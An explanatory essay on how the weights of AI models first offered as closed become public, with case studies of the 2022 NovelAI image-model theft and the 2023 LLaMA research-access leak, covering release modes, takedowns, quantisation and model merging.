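# Leaks and later open releases of AI models first offered as closed

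## How models are released and how their weights get out

Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish a model's weights as a file that anyone can download. Others offer the model only as an online service, or give copies only to people they have approved. Several models that were first restricted in these ways have since become public. Intruders stole some, people with permission to hold a copy passed on others, and developers themselves released others. The main cases run from 2019, when OpenAI began releasing its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, to 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 after first offering it as a service.

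Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers in a trained model. A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs improve. Performance also depends on factors such as the model's architecture and training data, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on open models. But someone who wants to use a finished model needs only the file of weights, a program to run it and enough hardware, which makes the file valuable to a thief. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Security researchers at RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), noted that whoever acquires the weights could in some cases use the full model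 for a tiny fraction of its training cost.

### What a developer controls while it alone holds the weights

As long as nobody else has a model's weights, every request passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can ask customers who they are, close the accounts of those who misuse the model, limit how many requests they send, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor traffic for patterns of abuse. It can also change or withdraw the model. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which it could not have recalled in the same way.

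OpenAI made a similar point in its comment to the NTIA on open weights. It had cut off groups that were using its models to help with cyberattacks, and it argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the groups could have run the model on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the reasoning is hard to dispute.

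Other controls also weaken once a model's weights are out. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Corrections reach only the users who choose to install them. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made also become easy to remove, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

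A copied model keeps the effects of its training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon will still refuse on a stranger's computer, at least until the stranger trains it a little further. This further training, or fine-tuning, can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and Tse and colleagues add that an attacker can prompt the model to write the examples itself. Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against such tampering than defences added after training. A developer that expects its model to stay closed has less reason to remove this material, since it can rely on filters at the server. If such a model leaks, it may well be easier to misuse than one built for open release.

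Closed models can still be misused. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. Some developers also let users fine-tune their models remotely, which NTIA lists among the ways to get past a closed model's safeguards. But the developer can see some of this and respond.

### Release modes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models published with all their data and code. Four modes are enough to explain how weights get out, because that depends mainly on who has the file.

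| Release mode | Who has the file | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | At most, see selected results | DeepMind's Gopher, when DeepMind announced it |
| API-only access | The developer and any firm that runs servers for it | Send requests and receive answers; sometimes fine-tune at a distance | OpenAI's GPT-3, at its original release |
| Gated weights | The developer and every approved recipient | Run, study and alter the model, under conditions | Stable Diffusion's research stage, 2022 |
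| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Run, study, alter and pass on the model, whatever the licence allows | DeepSeek R1 |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Chatbots and image generators used through a website or app belong in the same row, because their users never receive the weights either.

People call both API-only access and gated release "closed" because the public cannot download the model in either case, but only gated release gives out copies. A developer offering API-only access has a limited number of servers and staff to protect, while one that gates its weights depends on every approved recipient to keep a promise not to share their copy. Gating still puts an obstacle in the way, but Solaiman considered it unreliable as a technical barrier because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients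 share their login details or send the file to a colleague.

The usual classifications do little to distinguish models with gated weights from models whose weights are not released at all. The scale that Bengio and colleagues use has seven levels, the first four of which are "often referred to as 'closed'", but it goes straight from fine-tuning over an API to public download, with no level for gated weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) separates gated from non-gated downloads but counts only non-gated downloads as open-source release, so gated weights are treated as closed by default. A claim about whether closed models leak therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of model it covers.

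Some restrictions on downloading weights are nominal. Meta asks visitors to the download page for *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) to share their contact information and accept a licence. This is closer to registering users than to selecting trusted ones, so such a model counts here as having open weights.

A developer may also use staged release, moving a model from one mode to another on a schedule, with time between the steps to watch for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for testing, then widened access and offered an API, and finally released the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Under any schedule, a developer cannot close a model again after releasing its weights.

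### Four routes to publication

A leak is any publication of weights without the developer's permission, and it can start with an outsider or with someone the company trusts. In a theft, an intruder breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights. The thief can then remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives as one reason to protect weights with special hardware. Bengio and colleagues wrote that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a company that sold image generation, although it may be true of the largest developers.

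Other leaks happen without a break-in, when an employee, customer or researcher who already has the file passes it on. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts how Meta's language model LLaMA leaked this way in 2023, a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. Developers have to guard against both insiders and outsiders, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out, but the remedies differ. Better network security does not stop a recipient from breaking an agreement, and the surest protection against that is to hand out fewer copies.

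In a later open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights of a model it first offered as closed. Unlike a leak, this involves no security failure. The developer may have planned the release from the start or decided on it under commercial pressure. For someone who relied on the model staying closed, the outcome is much the same as after a leak, because people outside the company have the weights.

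The remaining route is an early upload, in which a model's weights appear shortly before their planned public release. Stability AI first gave the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release "soon". Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered the model as a hosted service, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records a report that they surfaced on the message board 4chan before the release date. Something similar seems to have happened to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reports that a file of almost 820 gigabytes appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face shortly before the official release, apparently by accident.

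Uploads shortly before a planned open release are poor evidence of how well companies guard models they mean to keep closed. The developer has often already given copies to partners, and nobody has much reason to protect weights that will be public within days. Counting these uploads together with thefts makes closed release look less secure than it is.

Others can reproduce a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also describes attempts to replicate a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Rivals can build a model of similar ability with no access to the original, which is called independent reproduction. Both methods produce new weights, which limits what keeping the original weights secret can achieve. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on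 prominent benchmarks.

### File size and quantised copies

How many people can use a published file depends a good deal on its size, which depends on how precisely it stores each weight. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. At that precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The reported Llama upload fits this calculation, since 405 billion × 2 bytes is 810 gigabytes.

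Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision. There are 65,536 codes for each weight at 16 bits but only 32 at 5 bits, so the conversion rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. At about 5 bits each, the 70 billion parameters take up 70 billion × 5 ÷ 8 bytes, or roughly 44 gigabytes. The 16-bit version takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two data-centre graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 5-bit version fits on one such card, or in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

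Quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits, requires no new data, as NTIA notes, so anyone who has the full file can make a quantised copy. The loss of quality is usually modest at around 5 bits per weight. But nobody can reverse the rounding exactly, so a person who posts only a quantised copy has published a slightly worse version of the original.

### Time to public weights

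The simplest measure of how long a closed release lasted is the time to public weights, the number of days between a model's first closed availability and the day anyone could download its weights. For Stable Diffusion, the count could begin with the hosted service or with the first researcher's download, and the choice matters because the period was so short. If a model's weights have never become public, the days elapsed so far give only a minimum.

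Interpreting the number of days between a model's closed release and its weights becoming public requires knowing, among other things, who had copies before then. A leak from a group of approved researchers is some evidence about how well gated weights stay private, but almost none about API-only access, where users never receive the weights.

The published model is often a relative of the one people were using. It may be a quantised copy, an earlier version, or a base model, the general-purpose model that a company then customises into a closed product. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 through an API in July 2026. The next month, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. Publishing version 1.2 would not by itself make version 1.1 public.

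Withdrawing or banning a published model can make it harder to get, but it doesn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers put the language model WizardLM 2 online and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it, and they uploaded it again elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which stops many casual users, and NTIA points out that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more force. MacCarthy argues on similar grounds that a government ban could drive a dangerous open model underground.

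### Why duration matters

A regulatory designation is a legal classification of a model, for example as posing systemic risk, that brings added duties, and some propose a lighter one for closed models. The reasoning has some merit. Tse and colleagues, writing about risk thresholds in general, hold that proprietary models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds" because safeguards and restricted access offset part of the risk, provided that the company governs itself well. Even an essay in defence of open models, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, grants that closed access and filters measurably lower risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. NTIA was more cautious in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, which said that the protections around closed models might add a good deal but that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was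 limited. The case for lighter treatment assumes that the model stays closed, and so do most tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that existing evaluation practices, which evaluators designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the risks that open weights add. Only one of the 37 families of open models it reviewed met all its criteria. Tse and colleagues would have developers test again whenever the release mode changes, but developers can't schedule a test before a leak they don't expect, so a regulator who offers lighter treatment has to judge beforehand how likely the weights are to leak.

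## NovelAI, 2022: an image model stolen from its maker

In October 2022, intruders stole an image generator from NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, and the files were soon available for anyone to download. NovelAI had not given the weights to any customer or researcher. Subscribers typed a description into a website and received a picture, so this is a case of API-only access.

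The US company Anlatan, which runs NovelAI, had opened the image service on 3 October. Nieman Lab describes outrage on Japanese Twitter, where rumours spread that NovelAI was simply taking drawings from the internet. Virginia Hilton, the company's community manager, attributed the outrage to how accurately the model imitated anime, the Japanese animation style. NovelAI also had to pause the service for emergency maintenance when a spike overloaded its infrastructure.

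NovelAI had made the model by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on a collection of anime pictures. Stable Diffusion's weights were already public, so many hobbyists had the software and hardware to run such a model. A Stable Diffusion model of that generation has about a billion parameters, or roughly 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which makes it far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who obtained NovelAI's weights could copy them in minutes and run them on a gaming computer the same day.

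### The break-in

The intruders got into the company's private code repositories and took image models and the software that ran them. The files then spread by torrent, a download method in which users get pieces of a file from one another rather than a central server.

The usual date for the break-in is 6 October. stopleakedmodel (2023), an anonymous Hugging Face user, gave that date in the title of a Japanese complaint about the leak, and said the intruders had reached NovelAI's GitHub account and "secondary repositories". Anlatan did not date the breach in its later legal notices, but it confirmed that both the model and code had leaked. In a takedown notice of 30 November, published by GitHub (2022), the company complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code". It added that the user had pasted in its backend software, hydra, from a repository the user was not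 authorised to access. Anlatan swore under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate.

If the files were stolen on 6 October, the time to public weights was at least three days. It may have been slightly longer, depending on when the first complete copy went up, but the torrent was circulating by the end of October. That makes the maximum 28 days, which is still very short for a commercial product.

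The figure of three days is little evidence of how strong NovelAI's defences were, because the weights must have existed on the company's systems before the launch, and the launch may simply have drawn the intruders' attention. But the case shows that API-only access can fail without any customer or researcher breaking a promise. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta had already given copies to outsiders, and in the Miqu case of 2024 a customer's employee passed on a Mistral model. NovelAI's weights leaked even though it had no such recipients. The safety of weights kept in-house depends on the company's own security, including that of any outside service where it stores code or models.

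This result is a poor guide to API-only models in general, because Anlatan had existed for only sixteen months and a file of a few gigabytes is much easier to copy unnoticed than one of several hundred. A large developer has more to steal, but it can also spend more on security.

### Takedown notices and disputed software

On 12 November, Anlatan sent Google two copyright complaints about notebooks on Colab, a Google service that runs code in the browser. It said people were using the notebooks to distribute leaked NovelAI checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, reproduces both complaints. In one, Anlatan said Google's form would not accept the notebook's address. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2022) lists another notice from NovelAI, dated 22 November.

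In its notice to GitHub eight days later, Anlatan named one repository and 23 forks, copies that other users make under their own accounts. The company had caught the repository's owner distributing its model and code once before. The repository's name began with "ImageAI", but 16 of the 23 forks had names beginning with "NovelAI", which suggests that the owner renamed the original after most of the copying. All the names included "lowvram", meaning a version for graphics cards with little memory, so part of the appeal was that people could run the model on cheap hardware.

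The main repository linked to the leaked files, so taking it down would not remove the files themselves. Torrents are even harder to stop, because every downloader may hold a copy and no single recipient of a complaint can delete them all. On 13 September 2023, almost ten months after the notice to Hugging Face, LibreSD (2023) uploaded 19 files to the site under the title *NovelAI*. If the files matched that title, the stolen model was back on a mainstream host. NovelAI had not yet released any image weights of its own.

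People also argued about software that could run the leaked files without containing them. NovelAI explained in a technical post that it had modified Stable Diffusion's architecture and training process. One change was to use the output of the second-to-last layer of CLIP, the part that turns the user's words into numbers, instead of the final layer. A program that ignored this change could still load the stolen weights but would produce worse pictures.

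AUTOMATIC1111, the pseudonymous developer of the most popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, quickly added features that let the interface run the leaked model properly. Critics accused the developer of copying leaked code, which the developer denied, and Stability AI banned AUTOMATIC1111 from its Discord community over the affair. The accusation mattered because copying stolen code, which was Anlatan's complaint about hydra, is much easier to object to than writing compatible software from a public description. Software written from a public description is enough to make a leaked model useful.

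### How the model spread through merging

Hobbyists soon modified the model as well as copying it. Some fine-tuned it on their own pictures, which adjusts its weights slightly. Many also merged it with other models, which requires no training and takes minutes on a home computer.

In the simplest kind of merge, a program takes two models with the same architecture and averages them, weight by weight:

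merged weight = (1 − α) × weight in model A + α × weight in model B

Here α is the share given to model B. If a weight is 0.40 in A and 0.80 in B, and α is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. The program repeats this for each of the billion or so weights. The merged model usually works when A and B derive from the same original model, in this case Stable Diffusion, because the weight in a given position still has roughly the same function in both.

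A second method, called "add difference", uses three models. The program subtracts model C from model B, which leaves roughly what B learned that C did not, and adds some fraction of that to model A. *aichan pick*, a page of anime models that a hobbyist collected, gives a recipe of this kind for a model named Treebark. It begins:

Anything V3 + 0.2 × (animefull − animesfw)

The maker of Treebark took a fifth of the difference between "animefull" and "animesfw" and added it to Anything V3, a popular anime model. "Animefull" is what complainants on Hugging Face call the leaked NovelAI model, and "animesfw", judging by its name, is a version trained only on safe-for-work pictures. The next step subtracts animefull from another hobby model and adds the whole difference. The result is then merged with a model called BasilMix, using a separate share for each of the network's 25 blocks. If the shares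 follow the usual convention, this merge replaces eight blocks entirely and leaves seven unchanged. The final step adds a fifth of the difference between two more models.

Treebark's descent from the leak is unusually well documented because its recipe lists the files. For most models the evidence is weaker. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, another Hugging Face thread, a user asks the maker of an anime model whether it contains the leak, hoping to avoid using stolen weights by accident. The maker answers that the leak was not the base but could have come in through a merge, and cannot confirm it: "I forgot which models I merged it with." The maker promises to use only models that had not leaked in the next version, but says remaking the current one would be expensive.

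Other links are only alleged. A user named crackedNovelailLEAKmodel complained on the page of xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0* that animefull had been mixed into the model, and stopleakedmodel posted the complaint about the October break-in on the page of another merged model, endlessMix. In the thread on Anything V3, an anonymous poster cited Anlatan's complaints to Google as evidence against that model. Other users called this spam, with some reason, because the complaints concern NovelAI's own checkpoint files and do not mention Anything V3. One asked whether NovelAI had itself stolen art to train its model.

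Hobbyists widely believed that Anything V3 descended from the leak, and many later anime models used Anything V3 as an ingredient. If they were right, the stolen weights ended up in a large share of the anime models people ran at home over the following year or two. I think this is a reasonable guess, but probably too strong to present as a documented finding.

 Recipes such as Treebark's prove individual links, and nobody can work out from them how common the descendants were overall.

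Merging makes a stolen model hard to trace because it changes nearly every number in the file. A hosting site can block an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single number gives a different fingerprint. Repeated merging also dilutes the original. If three hobbyists in turn average the latest version equally with an unrelated model, NovelAI's share falls to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth.

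Anyone who has the original NovelAI model can still test whether another model descends from it. They can subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from those of both models and check whether the differences point in the same direction. A strong match would be good evidence of descent. But they have to choose which model to test first, and they can't tell from a match whether its maker used the leaked file knowingly or got it through someone else's merge.

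Removing the stolen part is harder than detecting it. A hobbyist who wanted to subtract the leaked weights first needed a copy of them. For a simple merge, anyone who has the exact leaked file and knows the share α can reverse the sum and recover the other model, apart from small rounding errors. Without the recipe they have to guess, and any training after the merge builds on the mixture. One hobbyist published a model based on Anything V3 with, by the hobbyist's account, most of the NovelAI model removed, and then merged it with several others, two of them listed only as question marks.

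### The official weights

NovelAI itself eventually published the model. The first entry in its official Hugging Face repository, *nai-anime-v1-full*, is dated 20 August. Two other sources indicate that the year was 2024: terracottahaniwa (2024) uploaded a copy of a sister model, Furry Beta V1.3, on 23 August 2024, and the *‘anime AI’ directory* on gwern.net lists NovelAI's announcement of the V1 weights under 2024. The official release came 687 days after the service launched.

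On the model's page, NovelAI calls it the company's oldest anime model and offers it for research and personal use. Two licences both apply. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which Stable Diffusion also used, forbids a list of harmful uses. The Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence forbids commercial use and requires users to give credit and to share altered versions under the same terms. NovelAI kept the download small by leaving out the parts that users could copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

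The release gave hobbyists a lawful source for a model that many of them already had. It did not settle the legal status of older merges, which their makers had often published under the RAIL-M licence alone, without the ban on commercial use. It also made it harder to tell whether a new merge used the stolen copy, because traces of NovelAI's first model can now come from the lawful release.

*Image Generation Models*, NovelAI's user guide, lists four sets of released weights: Furry Beta V1.3, Anime V2, and the full and curated versions of the first anime model. The V2 weights came later than the others. When V4.5 was NovelAI's newest model, an older copy of the guide still listed V2 as available to subscribers and mentioned no download. By the time the current guide appeared, NovelAI had withdrawn all four models from its service.

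NovelAI lists no weights for V3 or any later model. V3 went on sale on 15 November 2023, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous guide by a user, which also identifies the leaked model as V1. By early December 2026 the company had kept V3 closed for more than three years. The guide, written after September 2024, asks why V3 is so much better than the models people can run at home and whether those models will ever catch up, which suggests that V3 had not leaked by then.

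## LLaMA, 2023: research access and a leak within a week

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered gated weights, which researchers had to apply for. A week later anyone could download them. Unlike the NovelAI leak nearly five months earlier, this one involved no break-in, and it almost certainly began with someone Meta had approved.

### The terms of access

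Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, although most people could not download the weights. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, and Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society. It wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study why language models produce biased, toxic or false text.

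Applicants for access to Meta's LLaMA filled in a Google form. According to the instructions on the project's code page, successful applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download. They pasted the link into a short script, which downloaded the files. It soon became clear that the link also worked for people Meta had not approved.

It is hard to tell how carefully Meta checked applicants. *Meta's LLaMA leak*, published by The Decoder, mentions numerous Reddit comments saying that the company granted access while asking few questions, but this is second-hand evidence. Two US senators later asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria.

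### From one download link to 403 repositories

A user called llamanon posted the first torrent link in a thread about role-playing with chatbots on 4chan's technology board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date it to Friday 3 March. The weights therefore became public after six or seven days.

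Someone then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on Meta's LLaMA page to add the torrent link beside the application form, and presented the change in the title as a way to save bandwidth. A second pull request contained a link to another set of weights. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official version and told The Verge that they matched.

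Over the weekend Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and grew impatient. The files that had already arrived included the leaker's own signed link, which still worked and was almost twenty times faster than the torrent. Presser published the link with a script called llama-dl, and Meta shut it off about two hours later. In an interview transcript posted under the same name, shawwn describes leaving a party at around two in the morning to copy everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. The copying took 90 minutes, after which the script worked again.

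Meta could disable the link because its own servers were supplying the files, but doing so did not affect the copies people had already made. The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes, as expected for 118 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. This was over a hundred times the size of a Stable Diffusion model but still small enough to download in an afternoon.

Presser thought an approved applicant, rather than a Meta employee, had leaked the files, because it was applicants who received such links. Meta could presumably have identified the person by checking the link against its records. Such tracing may deter a careful recipient, but it can identify the leaker only after the leak.

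Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company began asking websites to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, osanseviero announced one such request and invited Meta and the uploader to discuss it publicly. Clément Delangue, the site's chief executive, warned users against uploading the weights.

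A firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a later notice on 20 March, 17 days after the leak, asking it to remove llama-dl. The firm had looked at a sample of the forks and believed that all or most infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, far more than NovelAI's notice had covered.

As in NovelAI's case, the notice removed an easy way to get the model but left the torrents working. Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a Hugging Face copy converted to a more convenient format, includes a new torrent, dated 4 April, of all the sizes, two weeks after GitHub acted. The takedowns probably most affected people who wanted to publish under their own names. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out at the time that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked files.

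### Why small models mattered

LLaMA was far more useful to hobbyists than its size suggested. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks.

They achieved this partly by training for longer. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and earlier research had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, or 20 per parameter. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about 143 per parameter, and found that it was still improving. Longer training costs the developer more but does not make the finished model more expensive to run, so anyone who obtained the file benefited from Meta's spending.

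Quantisation reduced the hardware requirements further. The weights alone need this much memory:

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

By 5 March one user was running the largest model at 8-bit precision on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. Others ran LLaMA on a gaming card. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. In mid-March he noted that people had the smallest version running, "glacially slowly", on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

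The first users were still disappointed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate program chooses among them. Presser found that Meta's example program allowed too much randomness and had no penalty for repetition, so the text kept repeating itself. Once these settings were changed, Presser thought the output felt close to GPT-3. NovelAI's stolen model had a similar problem until hobbyists adjusted their software to suit it, and both fixes took days.

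### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was also hard to use because it was a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an interview, Presser predicted that someone would turn it into a private equivalent of ChatGPT within two years. Researchers at Stanford published a rough version a week later.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They gave samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a closed model available through an API, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on those examples, which took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs and cost under $100.

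The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is a striking result for $600, but with only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The questions were also single requests, such as writing an email, and the team reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did.

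Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at about $300. The team gave Vicuna and ChatGPT 80 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, two areas in which Vicuna was also weak.

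The low prices are slightly misleading because they leave out what Meta paid to train the base model. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics card), whereas training the base model took about 82,000, which would have cost around $340,000 at Alpaca's price per hour. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford researchers, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, so the base model remained "a key bottleneck".

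### What the leak added

Alpaca and Vicuna, or something very similar, would probably have appeared without the leak, although people often cite them as consequences of it. Both came from university researchers, whom Meta had invited to apply for access. The Stanford team behind Alpaca thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA, adopted its non-commercial terms and asked for guidance before publishing any weights. Douwe Kiela, a former Facebook researcher, told The Stanford Daily that the race to fine-tune LLaMA began as soon as the model came out.

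Approved access also led to some of the misuse. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot called BasedGPT from the 13-billion-parameter model, and users got it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Ortega said the download was legitimate. If so, Meta's screening failed in this case even without a leak.

The leak mainly let more people use the model, including hobbyists with no institution behind them, many of whom worked on making it run on cheap machines. It also made the universities' published methods more useful. Taori and colleagues held back Alpaca's weights but released the 52,000 training examples, so anyone with the leaked 7-billion-parameter model could repeat the fine-tuning for about $100. Without the leak, that method would have been useful mostly to other approved researchers.

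### Predictions of harm and the senators' letter

After the leak, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more that as such models spread, someone would be more likely to discover a dangerous ability that nobody yet knew about. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst combination, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

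On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how few protections it had. They objected that Meta appeared to have done no serious assessment of what would happen if the weights got out, and asked whether it had considered giving researchers an API, or a restricted environment on its own servers, instead of the files. They said little against open research itself, and granted that outsiders can find flaws in open models that are hard to study in closed ones.

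Offering LLaMA only through an API would have prevented this leak, but also much of the research. Researchers could fine-tune LLaMA into Alpaca on their own terms because they had the model weights. A restricted environment might have allowed some of this work, though Meta would have had to pay for the computing and decide which experiments to permit.

The senators also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA complied. The comparison is accurate but has little to do with the leak. Nobody had trained LLaMA, a base model, to refuse requests, and approved recipients got the same model as everyone else.

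Defenders of wider access doubted that the harm would be large. Presser argued that using a language model for crime takes talent and time, and recalled that similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 had mostly not come true. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers quoted by The Verge, wrote that, apart from things like students cheating and error-filled journalism, there did not seem to be any documented cases of the long-predicted malicious use.

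The evidence from the following months fits the sceptics better, although it is thin. The senators wrote three months after the weights became public and had every reason to list the worst cases. Their examples of actual use were people automating conversations on Tinder and Stanford's demonstration of Alpaca, which the university had taken offline in March because of hosting costs and inadequate filters. For malware, phishing and fraud, they cited misuse of ChatGPT, a closed model. Criminals who could already get help from a popular chatbot had less need for a model that was harder to run.

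However, the absence of reports is weak evidence that the leak did little harm. When someone misuses an API, the developer may notice and publish the case. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models, and a fraudulent email does not normally reveal which model wrote it. The leak evidently did not cause a visible disaster, but it could have caused a moderate amount of extra spam without anyone being able to show it.

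Stella Biderman, who directed the research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that breaking the terms of a release made in good faith would reduce trust and make it harder for companies to share models. Meta nevertheless made its next release more open.

### Meta's releases after the leak

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama 2* page offers it to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". Users still had to request a link, but Meta no longer restricted downloads to researchers and allowed commercial use, so the release counts as open weights. Llama 2 was a new model, and its release did not change the terms on which Meta had shared the first LLaMA. It later became the base of the Mistral model that leaked as Miqu.

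Meta kept this policy for the next two generations. Llama 3.1 405B appeared on Hugging Face shortly before its planned release in July 2024, but Meta lost little more than control of the launch date. OpenAI's gpt-oss was also uploaded early the following year. Meta relaxed parts of its licence as well. Llama 2 and Llama 3 users could not train other models on the models' outputs, but Llama 3.1 users could if they gave credit. Meta tightened other restrictions, and from Llama 3.2 onwards it withheld rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union.

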